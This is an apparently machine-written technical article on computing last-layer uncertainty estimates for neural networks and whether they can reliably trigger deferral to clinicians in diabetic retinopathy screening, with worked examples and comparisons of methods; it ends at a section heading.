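# Can last-layer uncertainty estimates be trusted to trigger deferral in safety-critical systems?

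## What last-layer uncertainty is and what deferral asks of it

A last-layer uncertainty estimate is a score for how doubtful a neural network's prediction is, computed from the network's final layer alone. Engineers want such scores mainly for deferral, which means handing a case to a person or another system instead of acting on the network's prediction. A typical use is screening for diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease that can cause blindness. A classifier uses a photograph of the back of the eye to decide whether the patient needs a specialist. If its uncertainty score is too high, the photograph goes to a doctor instead.

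In *Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, Mardhani (2026) trained a small final layer on top of RETFound, a network that other researchers had already trained on retinal images, and left the lower layers unchanged. On 366 photographs from a public collection, APTOS 2019, the classifier missed no disease in the other 293 after deferring the 73 most uncertain. That result rests on few cases, since the classifier had missed only three eyes that needed referral before any deferral. Mardhani then tested the same final layer, without retraining, on a second public collection, DDR. With a fifth of the photographs again deferred, the classifier still missed 519 of the roughly 660 eyes that needed referral among the photographs it kept.

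### Backbone, features and head

An image classifier passes its input through many layers. All but the last make up the backbone, which turns the image into features, a vector of numbers also called a representation or an embedding. RETFound's vector has 1,024 numbers. The head is the small final layer that turns the features into a prediction. The simplest head computes a weighted sum of the features for each class, then uses the softmax function to convert the sums into probabilities that add up to one. A backbone is frozen when its weights no longer change, and a head trained on a frozen backbone is also called a probe.

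This arrangement has become common because a good backbone takes far more compute to train than a head. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, present a general-purpose image backbone from Meta that is meant to stay frozen, so that many tasks can use the features from a single pass, each with its own head. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) describes a head with about 2.1 million trainable parameters on the seven-billion-parameter version of that backbone, or about three parameters for every ten thousand in the backbone. The review *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025) notes that training only the head cannot realign the features to a new kind of image, and that good scores on well-curated benchmarks may overstate how robust the frozen features are.

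Older and more thorough methods of measuring uncertainty use the whole network. A Bayesian neural network replaces each weight's single value with a probability distribution and averages its predictions over many plausible settings of the weights. Doing this nearly exactly takes too much computation for ordinary use. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) used 512 of Google's specialised processors for networks as small as 20 layers, and a single sample of the weights could take tens of thousands of passes through the training data. Some approximations need less computation, but Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, note that the standard one doubles the number of parameters to learn and adds computation to every prediction.

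The main alternative to last-layer methods is the deep ensemble, a set of networks, usually five, that start from different random weights and are trained separately. Uncertainty is high where their predictions disagree. Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?*, call ensembles the gold standard for performance but their computational demands prohibitive. Methods differ in how much of their computation falls in training and how much in use. In a comparison on models of atomic forces, *Bayesian Neural Networks versus deep ensembles for uncertainty quantification* (2025) reports that an ensemble took 0.03 seconds to make its test-set predictions, while a Bayesian network that drew 20 samples of its weights took 0.64 seconds. Training took a little over an hour for either. Those networks were small, and five copies of a seven-billion-parameter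 backbone would need far more computation.

A last-layer estimate avoids nearly all of this computation by treating the backbone as known and estimating only the head's uncertainty, for instance by checking which other heads would have fitted the training data about as well. *Beyond Accuracy* (Jebeli, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 242,000 retinal photographs, used ensembles of this sort, with five small heads on one frozen backbone. But the head receives only the features, so if the backbone maps an unfamiliar image onto the same features as a familiar one (feature collapse), no calculation in the head can recover the difference.

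### Two sources of uncertainty, and how to score a score

Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data could reduce it. For example, a classifier has epistemic uncertainty about photographs from a certain camera if its training data included none. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity or noise in the data, such as a blurred photograph or a lesion on which experts disagree, and more data of the same kind would not reduce it.

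The division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is useful but not clean. Gillis and Trappenberg treat it as a modelling convention, since the same variability can count as either kind depending on the model and the features. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) finds contradictions in how machine learning researchers use the two terms. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) constructs a case in which no amount of data from the setting where the model operates lowers the epistemic uncertainty, but one observation of a different kind removes it. More data therefore helps only if it is the right kind of data.

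The simplest score is confidence, the highest class probability that the model outputs, also called the maximum softmax probability. With two classes, it ranges from 0.5 to 1. Confidence does not distinguish between the two sources of uncertainty, so a low value can reflect either source and a high value does not rule out either.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: among predictions with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 per cent should be right. Expected calibration error (ECE) summarises the disagreement. One sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the cases:

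ECE = Σ (cases in bin ÷ all cases) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Studies define positives differently, which causes much confusion. If the positives are diseased eyes, AUROC measures how well the classifier separates diseased eyes from healthy ones. If they are images unlike the training data, it measures how well the score identifies unfamiliar inputs. If they are the classifier's mistakes, it measures how well the score predicts errors.

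Detecting unfamiliar inputs is a different task from predicting errors, because a classifier can be right about a photograph from an unfamiliar camera and wrong about an ordinary one. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of models that may decline to answer, distinguishes the two corresponding reasons for declining. Novelty rejection applies to inputs too dissimilar from the training examples. Ambiguity rejection applies where the model cannot recover the right relation between input and label, for example because two classes overlap. Good deferral also depends on how the doctor would judge the case and on the value of the doctor's time.

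### A risk-coverage curve from ten cases

Selective prediction means answering only the cases whose score passes a threshold. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) applied two older measures of it to deep networks. Coverage is the share of cases the model answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases.

*Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) describes the usual way to plot a curve of risk against coverage: keep the most confident fraction of the predictions, defer the rest, record the error rate among those kept, and repeat for every fraction. In an invented example, ten retinal photographs are listed in order of confidence, and the classifier gets seven of them right.

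| Confidence | Prediction | Coverage if the model answers down to here | Errors among answered | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | right | 10% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.97 | right | 20% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.95 | right | 30% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.92 | right | 40% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.88 | wrong | 50% | 1 | 20% |
| 0.83 | right | 60% | 1 | 17% |
| 0.76 | right | 70% | 1 | 14% |
| 0.70 | wrong | 80% | 2 | 25% |
| 0.62 | right | 90% | 2 | 22% |
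| 0.55 | wrong | 100% | 3 | 30% |

The third and last columns give the curve. At a threshold of 0.75, the model answers seven cases and the error rate falls from 30 to 14 per cent. With a useless score, the error rate would stay near 30 per cent at every coverage. A perfect score would rank all three errors lowest, so the error rate would stay at zero up to 70 per cent coverage. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) measure real scores against this perfect ordering.

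Many studies summarize the curve by the area under it (AURC), where lower is better. AURC figures from different papers are not always comparable because definitions of that area differ slightly, as the Pap smear study notes of its own definition.

The same ten cases also give the AUROC for errors and the ECE. Pairing each of the three errors with each of the seven correct answers gives 21 pairs. The error has the lower confidence in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 17/21, or 0.81. The ECE here uses two bins, the five most confident cases and the other five. Average confidence is 0.94 and accuracy is 0.80 in the upper bin, compared with 0.69 and 0.60 in the lower. The classifier is overconfident in both bins, and the gaps average to an ECE of about 0.12.

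### Three requirements

A score used to trigger deferral must meet three requirements. It must rank errors as more uncertain than correct answers. This ranking must hold under distribution shift, when the data the model receives in use differs from the data developers used to train or test it. And whoever sets the threshold must know what error rate it corresponds to.

Good calibration does not guarantee good ranking, or the reverse. If all ten photographs above had the same confidence of 0.70, calibration would be perfect, because 70 per cent of the answers are right, and anyone accepting the cases would correctly expect 30 per cent errors. But the score could not be used to choose which photographs the doctor should see. If the original confidences were instead squeezed into the range from 0.95 to 1 without changing their order, the ranking and the risk-coverage curve would stay the same.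 But a hospital that accepted every case with a confidence of at least 0.95, expecting at most 5 per cent errors, would accept all ten and get three wrong.

In real systems, too, better calibration does not always come with better ranking. Mardhani applied temperature scaling, which divides the head's raw outputs by one constant, to a plain head on the APTOS images. ECE fell from 0.035 to 0.019, but the classifier made the same 44 mistakes and its AUROC for disease did not change. Temperature scaling cannot reorder cases by confidence when there are two classes, and Rabanser and Papernot find that it reorders them only a little when there are more. Jebeli and colleagues found that one backbone and head design had a higher AUROC but worse calibration for age-related macular degeneration (AUROC 0.911, ECE 0.257) than for diabetic retinopathy (AUROC 0.792, ECE 0.045). Those AUROC values measure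 how well the score ranks diseased eyes above healthy ones, not how well it finds errors, but they are still a reason not to infer good ranking from good calibration, or the reverse.

Geifman and El-Yaniv observed that selection needs only a coherent ranking, not true probabilities. That is correct as long as someone sets the threshold on labelled cases that resemble future ones. Keeping a coherent ranking when the data shift is harder, and the ranking failed outright in the move from APTOS to DDR. Mardhani concluded that the ranking itself had become weak, so poor calibration was only part of the problem. Rabanser and Papernot found a milder decline on artificially corrupted images and on tissue slides from a new hospital, where accuracy at a given coverage fell further below what a perfect ordering would achieve. Even when the ranking holds up, the same threshold lets through more errors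 if every kind of case becomes harder.

### The two mistakes of deferral

With the threshold at 0.75, the ten-case classifier makes one deferral mistake of each kind. It sends the doctor the photograph it classified correctly with confidence 0.62, and it keeps the one it misclassified with confidence 0.88.

A needless review takes a few minutes of a doctor's time. The doctor looks at the image and agrees with the classifier, and after a month of this the clinic knows how much time it is wasting and may well complain. When the classifier is confident and wrong, nobody looks at the image. Gillis and Trappenberg write that such an answer "may go unquestioned", and Jebeli and colleagues count silent failures on ambiguous cases among the concerns that hold back retinal screening systems, several of which already have regulatory clearance. The harm differs as well. *Not Just How Much, But Where*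 (2026), a study of deferral in retinopathy grading, notes that missing sight-threatening disease has irreversible consequences, whereas a false alarm leads only to a follow-up examination. Plain selective risk counts the two errors equally, so the study also tracks the share of dangerous cases that the model does not defer and calls safe.

Lowering the probability at which the classifier calls an eye diseased can also prevent missed cases, so it is worth checking how many needless reviews each method causes. On APTOS, Mardhani's best head missed no cases once that cut-off fell to 0.20, but it raised 67 false alarms. Deferring a fifth of the cases also left none missed, and Mardhani's rates imply that a doctor would have seen about 62 patients who did not need referral, counting both deferred cases and false alarms. By this estimate, using the uncertainty score avoided about five needless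 examinations, a much smaller benefit than "zero missed cases" suggests.

Mardhani could count the 519 missed eyes in DDR only because an expert had already graded every photograph there. A working clinic has no such grades for the cases the system accepts, so it may not notice these errors, while complaints about needless reviews would push it to defer fewer cases. To find the confident errors, someone has to re-examine a sample of the photographs the system was sure about.

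## How the estimates are computed

Most last-layer estimates are variations on Bayesian linear regression. They treat the backbone's feature vector, φ, as exact and calculate only how tightly the training examples constrain the head's weights and how much the remaining uncertainty in those weights affects the prediction for a new input.

### Bayesian linear regression on fixed features

Suppose the head predicts a number, such as a patient's blood pressure from a retinal photograph. The model is

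y = w·φ + noise

where w is the vector of head weights and the noise has variance σ². Before looking at any data, the analyst assumes that each weight has a Gaussian distribution around zero with variance 1/α. The number α is the prior precision. Precision is one over variance, so high precision means little doubt.

Bayes' rule multiplies this prior by the probability of the observed labels. In logarithms, the result (the posterior) is

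log p(w | data) = −(α/2) ‖w‖² − (1/2σ²) Σ (yₙ − w·φₙ)² + constant

The right-hand side is quadratic in w, so the posterior is Gaussian. Its precision matrix is minus the second derivative:

Λ = αI + (1/σ²) Σ φₙφₙᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix, and φₙφₙᵀ is the outer product of example n's features, a square table of their pairwise products. Each training example adds precision along the direction of its own features and none at right angles to it. The posterior covariance is the inverse, S = Λ⁻¹, and the variance of w·φ for a new input is

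v = φᵀSφ

*Variational Bayesian Last Layers* (Harrison, Willes and Snoek, 2024) gives the predictive variance for a new label as v + σ², where v is the epistemic variance and σ² is the aleatoric variance.

Λ does not depend on the labels, so if σ² is fixed in advance, v is the same whether 99 labels agree with one another or conflict. v therefore measures how much training data lay in the input's direction and gives no information about how well the head performed there.

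### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose the model has two features, the prior precision and noise variance are both 1, and all 99 training inputs have features (1, 0). Each input's outer product has a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, so the diagonal entries of Λ are 1 + 99 = 100 and 1. The diagonal entries of its inverse, S, are therefore 0.01 and 1.

- A new input at (1, 0) has variance 0.01.
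- An input at (0, 1) has variance 1, the same as before training.
- An input at (0.6, 0.8) has variance 0.6² × 0.01 + 0.8² × 1, or about 0.64.

If feature collapse puts a photograph from an unfamiliar camera at (1, 0) as well, it also gets a variance of 0.01.

With n examples at (1, 0), the variance there is 1/(1 + n), which is 0.01 for 99 examples and 0.001 for 999. More generally, if the training features have an average squared length of m along one of the main axes of the data, the variance along that axis is 1/(α + nm/σ²). For large n this is close to σ²/(nm), so the variance shrinks roughly as 1/n. The formula assumes that noise is independent across examples, so 99 near-identical photographs of one patient reduce the variance as much as photographs of 99 patients would.

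The variance at (0, 1) stays at 1/α no matter how many examples are added at (1, 0). Halving α from 1 to 0.5 doubles this variance to 2 but raises the variance at (1, 0) only from 0.0100 to 0.0101. The prior alone therefore determines the uncertainty in directions the data do not cover.

Almost the same arithmetic applies to the classifier heads in *Variational Filtering for Bayesian Last Layers with an Independent Binary Probit Surrogate* (Marković, Heins and colleagues, 2026), which were trained on features from DINOv3. The paper replaces the softmax with a yes-or-no question for each class, for which the precision update is the regression formula with a noise variance of 1. The prior precision is also 1, as in the example. The labels do not affect the covariance matrix, so all classes share one.

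Marković and colleagues regard the unlimited shrinkage as a defect. As the variance approaches zero, the head's confidence comes to depend on how much data it has processed in total, regardless of the evidence about the particular input. To prevent this, they add a small amount q to the variance of every weight before each new batch of data. If each batch contributes precision λ along some direction, the variance in that direction settles near √(q/λ) instead of shrinking to zero. The size of q is a modelling choice, like α.

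### The last-layer Laplace approximation

Because a classifier's head outputs probabilities, the log posterior is no longer quadratic. The Laplace approximation replaces it with the quadratic that fits best at its peak. *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure for neural networks and provides a software library for it. A newer package, *laplax* (2025), does the same for the JAX programming framework.

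The procedure starts from a network trained in the ordinary way, by minimising a loss plus a penalty on large weights (weight decay). The penalty corresponds to a Gaussian prior and the usual cross-entropy loss to the probability of the labels, so the trained weights are at a peak of the posterior. The slope is zero at a peak, so the posterior's shape nearby depends mainly on its curvature. If the peak is sharply curved, small changes to the weights would fit the data much worse, so the weights are well determined. The approximate posterior is a Gaussian centred on the trained weights, with the inverse of the curvature matrix (the Hessian) as its covariance.

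For a head with two classes and one logit (the weighted sum before conversion to a probability), the curvature is

Λ = αI + Σ pₙ(1 − pₙ) φₙφₙᵀ

where pₙ is the head's own probability for example n. This is the regression formula with 1/σ² replaced by pₙ(1 − pₙ), which is 0.25 when the head is undecided and only about 0.01 when it is 99 per cent sure.

That replacement makes the variance in the worked example depend on the labels. If all 99 examples at (1, 0) have the same label, the trained weight on the first feature is about 3.35 and the head gives that label a probability of 0.966. The variance at (1, 0) is then 0.24, against 0.01 in the regression, and a hundred times as many unanimous examples would only halve it, to 0.12. If the labels were split about evenly, the variance would be 0.04 with 99 examples and 0.0004 with 9,900. A classifier's variance therefore shrinks as one over n where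 labels are mixed, but much more slowly where they all agree, because a weight of 5 or 10 fits unanimous labels nearly as well as one of 3.35.

With C classes and P features, the head has C × P weights and the full covariance matrix has (C × P)² entries, or about a trillion for 1,000 classes and 1,024 features. Daxberger and colleagues recommend a Kronecker factorisation, which approximates this matrix as a product of one C × C matrix and one P × P matrix, with about two million entries between them. Keeping only the diagonal takes less computation, but it performed significantly worse in their comparison.

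If the 99 regression inputs are moved from (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8), the true variance is 0.01 in that direction and 1 in the perpendicular direction, (0.8, −0.6). The diagonal entries of Λ are 36.64 and 64.36. Keeping only these gives a variance of 0.020 for the direction with data and 0.023 for the direction without, because the off-diagonal entries, which distinguish the two directions, are discarded.

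The prior precision usually needs tuning after training, because the weight decay used in training seldom gives sensible uncertainty estimates. Daxberger and colleagues choose the precision by maximising the marginal likelihood, which is the probability the model assigns to the training labels after averaging over the weights. This method needs no separate validation data. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig instead looked for a value that kept confidence high on validation images and low on random noise (*Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, 2020). Two hospitals that tune the same trained head differently can therefore get quite different variances from it.

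The method assumes that the posterior has a single Gaussian peak, which Gillis and Trappenberg object to. For a linear head on frozen features, the posterior does have a single peak, because the loss with weight decay has exactly one minimum. The Gaussian shape is an approximation, and it is least accurate where labels are unanimous and the true posterior has a long tail towards large weights.

### Averaging over the posterior

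The posterior gives each input a Gaussian distribution of logits, with mean m from the trained head and variance v. To get one probability, the method averages the sigmoid function over that distribution. The average has no exact formula, but a long-standing approximation, named after the probit function it borrows, is very close:

p ≈ sigmoid( m / √(1 + πv/8) )

A logit of 2 gives a probability of 0.881 with zero variance. With a variance of 1, the denominator is 1.18, so the logit shrinks to 1.69 and the probability falls to about 0.845. The probability falls because the sigmoid flattens at high values. Raising the logit from 2 to 3 adds 0.07 to the probability, while lowering it to 1 subtracts 0.15, so averaging over logits on both sides of 2 moves the probability towards one half.

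Kristiadi and colleagues prove that this averaging never changes the predicted class in the binary case. The denominator is positive, so the logit keeps its sign. They present this as an advantage, because adding uncertainty cannot reduce the trained network's accuracy. For deferral, it also means that a binary last-layer Laplace estimate can help only by changing how cases rank by confidence, which requires v to differ between them. If every input had the same v, the averaged confidence would defer the same patients as plain confidence.

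With more than two classes, a common extension divides each class's logit by its own denominator. Eschenhagen, Daxberger and colleagues (2021), in *Mixtures of Laplace Approximations for Improved Post-Hoc Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, compare this to temperature scaling with a separate temperature for each class and input. This division can change the predicted class. For example, a class with logit 2 and variance 4 drops to 1.25, below another class with logit 1.7 and no variance. If the classes share one covariance matrix, as in the head described by Marković and colleagues, the denominators are equal and the order of the classes stays the same.

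A system can defer based on the averaged probability or the variance v. The averaged probability is low both for ambiguous inputs and for inputs whose feature vectors point in an unfamiliar direction. The variance depends mainly on that direction, but also on the length of the feature vector. Doubling every feature multiplies v by four, so an input whose features are all close to zero has almost no variance, no matter how unusual it is.

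### Variational last layers

Harrison and colleagues learn the covariance during training instead of reading it off the curvature afterwards. The head stores a mean weight vector w̄ and a covariance S, and gradient descent adjusts both to maximise a lower bound on the marginal likelihood. For regression, the quantity to maximise is

average over n of [ log N(yₙ; w̄·φₙ, σ²) − φₙᵀSφₙ/(2σ²) ] − (1/N) KL(posterior ‖ prior)

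N(yₙ; w̄·φₙ, σ²) is the Gaussian probability density of the label, and N in the last term is the number of examples. The logarithm increases as the fit improves, and the next term penalises variance at the training inputs. That penalty alone would drive S to zero. The KL divergence, which measures how far the learned distribution has moved from the prior, prevents this because it grows without limit as S shrinks. In the worked example, the two effects balance when 99 + 1 − 1/s = 0, so the variance s is 0.01, which is the exact answer.

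For softmax classifiers, the bound is not exact. Harrison and colleagues apply the same inequality twice to avoid sampling during training. This loosens the bound, and the learned covariance is the best one for that looser bound. They keep a separate P × P covariance for each class and ignore correlations between classes. At prediction time, they average predictions over a few samples of the head's weights.

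One can train such a head on frozen features or together with the backbone. Joint training lets the features adapt to the head, but each backbone weight is still a single value with no uncertainty estimate. Earlier researchers found that flexible features could make the head's posterior far too narrow under a similar objective. Harrison and colleagues did not see this in practice, and they attribute its absence to the randomness of training on small batches.

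A variational head learns the mean along with the covariance, so its predictions can be better or worse than an ordinary head's. On frozen features from the largest DINOv3 backbone, Marković and colleagues' closed-form head was more accurate than a variational head on all five tasks. With the smallest backbone, it had the best accuracy and likelihood on only two of the five, so the choice between heads depends on the features they receive.

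### Gaussian-process heads

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Its user specifies a kernel k(a, b), which states how strongly the outputs at two inputs should be correlated. With prior variance k(φ, φ) and n training examples, the variance at a new input is

v = k(φ, φ) − kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k

where the vector k holds the kernel values between the new input and each training example, and the matrix K holds those between the training examples. The subtracted term is the part of the prior variance that the training data have removed.

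If the kernel is the dot product of the features divided by α, this gives the same numbers as Bayesian linear regression. A more common choice is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which decays with distance and in its simplest form is k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖²/2). With the RBF kernel, variance returns to its prior value far from the data in every direction, including directions the data cover.

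An exact Gaussian process requires inverting an n × n matrix, where n is the number of training examples. For 100,000 images, that matrix has ten billion entries, so practical heads use an approximation. The best-known is the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP). According to Gillis and Trappenberg, it replaces the last layer with a fixed set of random features whose dot products approximate the kernel, which makes the head linear with a Gaussian posterior. SNGP also constrains the backbone during training so that the features roughly preserve distances between inputs, so it can't simply be added to a network that has already been trained.

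### Feature-density scores

Density scores ignore the head altogether and measure how close an input's features lie to those of the training set. The classic version computes the mean feature vector μ of each class and one covariance matrix Σ of the features around those means. The squared Mahalanobis distance to a class is

d² = (φ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ − μ)

and the score is the distance to the nearest class. It counts how many standard deviations away the input is, allowing for the shape of the cloud of training points.

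*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) fits a Gaussian with its own covariance to each class's features, sums the densities weighted by class frequency, and treats low density as high epistemic uncertainty. Fitting takes a single pass through the training data. The paper shows that a density model fitted to the features will not in general give calibrated class probabilities, so it uses the ordinary softmax output for aleatoric uncertainty. The softmax output should not be trusted for an input with low density, but when the density is high it shows whether the case is ambiguous.

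The three kinds of score can rank the same inputs differently. The table uses the 99 regression examples at (1, 0) and the RBF kernel from earlier. The Mahalanobis distance is calculated with an assumed spread of 0.1 in each direction.

| Features of new input | Variance, linear head | Variance, RBF Gaussian process | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), familiar | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
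| (1, 0), unfamiliar input mapped there | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.64 | 0.56 | 8.9 |
| (0, 1) | 1.00 | 0.87 | 14.1 |
| (3, 0) | 0.09 | 0.98 | 20.0 |

The linear head gives (3, 0) little variance because the data lie in the same direction from the origin. Both distance-based scores rank (3, 0) as the most unfamiliar input. None of the scores distinguishes between the two inputs at (1, 0).

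Density scores need many examples per class. With 1,024 features, a class with 1,024 or fewer examples has a covariance matrix with no inverse, so rare diseases require a shared covariance or some smoothing. Harrison and colleagues build the smoothing into a head that classifies by Mahalanobis distance. The head adds the uncertainty about each class's mean to the covariance Σ, so a class with few examples gets a wider distribution.

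### Sampling and ensembles of heads

One can also run several heads on the same features and measure how much they disagree, instead of using a formula for v. The heads may be random draws from a Laplace or variational posterior, copies of one head with a different random subset of features switched off in each (last-layer dropout), or separately trained heads.

The usual measure of disagreement between the heads is mutual information, which is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. Entropy is zero when a prediction is completely certain and, with two classes, reaches its maximum of one bit at 50:50. If two heads both give a disease a probability of 0.5, the mutual information is zero. If one gives 0.95 and the other 0.05, the mutual information is 0.71 bits, but the average is still 0.5, so the confidence of the averaged prediction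 is the same in both cases.

Separately trained heads are less useful for estimating uncertainty than they may appear. A linear head with weight decay has only one best setting of its weights for a given training set, so five heads that start from different random weights all reach the same setting if training runs to completion. Training each head on a different resample of the data produces some disagreement, but only in directions the data cover. In the worked example, every resample consists of points at (1, 0), so weight decay sets every head's second weight to zero. The heads would therefore agree perfectly at (0, 1), where the true posterior variance is largest.

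Gillis and Trappenberg describe two ways around this. One pulls each ensemble member towards its own random draw from the prior instead of towards zero, which would restore the variance at (0, 1). The other adds a term to the loss that rewards disagreement between members. Heads with a hidden layer can also reach different solutions, though they won't necessarily differ most on unfamiliar inputs.

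The number of heads drawn also limits precision. If the logits are Gaussian, a variance estimated from five random draws has a standard error of about 70 per cent of the true variance. With 100 draws, the number Kristiadi and colleagues used for their last-layer method, the standard error is about 14 per cent. Estimates from five draws are so noisy that they will misplace many cases in a ranking, even if the posterior is right.

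### What each method costs

The table below shows how the extra computation and storage grow with the number of training examples n, features P and classes C, once the features have been computed. For comparison, an ordinary linear head stores C × P weights and does about that many multiplications per prediction.

| Method | Fitting | Extra storage | Extra work per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian linear regression | nP² + P³ | P² | P² |
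| Last-layer Laplace, Kronecker-factored | n(P² + C²) + P³ + C³ | P² + C² | P² |
| Variational last layer, full covariance per class | nCP² per pass through the data | CP² | CP² |
| Exact Gaussian process | n³ | n² | n² |
| Gaussian process with D random features | nD² + D³ | D² | D² |
| Mahalanobis distance, shared covariance | nP² + P³ | P² | P² + CP |
| Feature density, covariance per class | nP² + CP³ | CP² | CP² |
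| H separate heads | H times one head | HCP | HCP |

With 1,024 features, P² is about a million, which is small compared with the computation in a pass through a large backbone. Harrison and colleagues note that using a diagonal covariance reduces the variational head's complexity to C × P, the same order as an ordinary head.

Eschenhagen and colleagues fitted a last-layer Laplace approximation to an image classifier in 43 seconds on one graphics card. Predicting the whole test set of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, then took 1.14 seconds, compared with 1.17 seconds for the plain network, a negligible difference. Memory use rose from 11 to 12 megabytes. An ensemble of five full networks took 3.8 seconds and used 55 megabytes. Kristiadi and colleagues, who sampled 100 heads instead of using a formula, measured 1.7 seconds, compared with 1.2 seconds for their plain network.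 Most of the fitting time is spent passing the training data through the backbone once, so a team that has stored the features from training the head can skip that step.

### Confidence far from the training data

The main theoretical argument for last-layer methods concerns inputs very far from the training data. A ReLU network's only nonlinear steps are piecewise linear, chiefly the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The network divides the input space into finitely many regions and is linear within each. Multiplying an input by a larger and larger number δ eventually moves it into a region that extends to infinity, where the logits grow in proportion to δ. Confidence then tends to 1 for almost any starting input, even random noise.

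Kristiadi and colleagues proved that a Gaussian distribution over the last layer alone prevents this in binary classification. Far out, the features grow in proportion to δ, so the mean logit m does too. The variance φᵀSφ contains the features twice and grows as δ². The probit formula divides m by a quantity close to √(πv/8), which also grows as δ, and the ratio levels off. The limit satisfies

confidence ≤ sigmoid( ‖μ‖ / √(πλ/8) )

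where ‖μ‖ is the length of the trained weight vector and λ is the smallest eigenvalue of S, the variance in the direction the data determine best. The right-hand side is always below 1.

The input with logit 2 and variance 1 had an averaged probability of 0.845. Assuming for simplicity that its features scale exactly with δ, moving it ten times further out gives a logit of 20 and a variance of 100. The plain head's confidence is then within about two parts in a billion of 1, while the averaged confidence is 0.959, close to its limit of 0.960. The Bayesian head is much less overconfident, but its confidence has still risen, so a system that defers below a threshold of 0.9 would defer the original input and accept the distant one.

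The ceiling can also be too high to matter. For the classifier trained on 99 unanimous examples at (1, 0), the weight is 3.35 and λ is 0.24, which puts the ceiling at 0.99998. More data generally raise it further, because λ shrinks as examples accumulate. Eschenhagen and colleagues extended the ceiling to several classes for networks without bias terms, using the multi-class probit formula, and noted that it also approaches 1 as the posterior variance goes to zero.

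The theorem's assumptions exclude many current systems. It does not apply to transformers, including RETFound and the largest DINOv3 model, because their attention and normalisation steps are not piecewise linear. "Far" also means only an ordinary input multiplied by a large number, and Kristiadi and colleagues acknowledge that their scaled test inputs are no longer images. A photograph from a new camera has pixel values in the usual range, so the theorem does not cover it.

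Their experiments on scaled noise mostly support the theory. With two-class versions of four image collections, the last-layer method lowered average confidence on noise from about 99 or 100 per cent to between 51 and 68 per cent. It also lowered confidence on ordinary test images, from 99.9 to 79.4 per cent for handwritten digits. With all classes included, a case their theorem does not cover, the method worked on three of the four collections. It failed on the ten handwritten digits, where its average confidence on noise was 99.9 per cent. Its AUROC for telling noise from digits was 0.096, which means the noise usually received the higher confidence. A Gaussian-process head trained on the same digits had an average confidence of 58.6 per cent on noise. These tests somewhat favoured the last-layer method, because the authors had tuned the prior with unscaled noise images.

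A year later, the same researchers, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, addressed the remaining overconfidence. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* adds a Gaussian process whose variance grows as δ³. The mean logit grows only as δ, so the ratio in the probit formula goes to zero and confidence falls to an even split between the classes. The Gaussian process can be added to a trained network without changing its mean logits. By design, it adds almost no variance near the training data, where most real inputs lie. To affect those inputs too, the researchers also apply it to hidden-layer features, where an input can be far from the training set even though its pixel values are ordinary.

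## Four views on whether to trust them

Researchers mostly agree on the formulas but disagree about whether the resulting number is a good reason to send a photograph to a doctor. Some think the last layer is enough. Others think the layers below it lose or obscure the information that matters most. A third group finds that plain confidence works about as well as any special estimate. A fourth sees no need to trust the score, because a hospital can test the threshold on labelled cases.

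### The last layer is enough

Wilson and colleagues make the broadest claim for last-layer estimates. In their view, a trained network's epistemic uncertainty comes from how the network uses its features, not from the features themselves. Suppose a retinal backbone has one feature that responds to small haemorrhages and another that responds to blur. A limited set of labelled photographs may not settle how much weight each should have in deciding whether to refer the patient. A posterior over the last layer's weights describes that uncertainty.

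Wilson and colleagues base their argument on a comparison of two uncertainty estimates for the same trained network. Both replace the network with a linear approximation around its trained weights, so methods much like Bayesian linear regression apply. One estimate lets every weight vary, while the other lets only the head's weights vary. If uncertainty about the backbone's weights mattered much, the whole-network estimate should do better, but they found no consistent advantage for it. Many researchers had assumed it was better, but apparently nobody had compared the two across a wide range of tasks. The supporting theory covers networks with random weights, and Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that they have not extended it to trained networks on realistic data.

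Kristiadi and colleagues had defended a narrower claim six years earlier, that being "a bit" Bayesian, in the last layer only, is enough to limit overconfidence far from the training data. They blamed this overconfidence on the usual practice of giving each weight a single value. They also favoured the Laplace approximation because it can be applied to a working classifier without retraining.

Harrison and colleagues observe that the more thorough Bayesian methods have seen little use because they are complicated and need a lot of computation, while cruder ones such as dropout have spread because they are easy. They designed the variational last layer to be just as easy to adopt, an approach they call "simplicity-first", and they cite several earlier studies in which last-layer models performed comparably to more complex Bayesian ones. If they are right about adoption, the realistic alternative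 to a last-layer estimate is often plain confidence, since few hospitals would run a full Bayesian network.

### The trouble lies below the head

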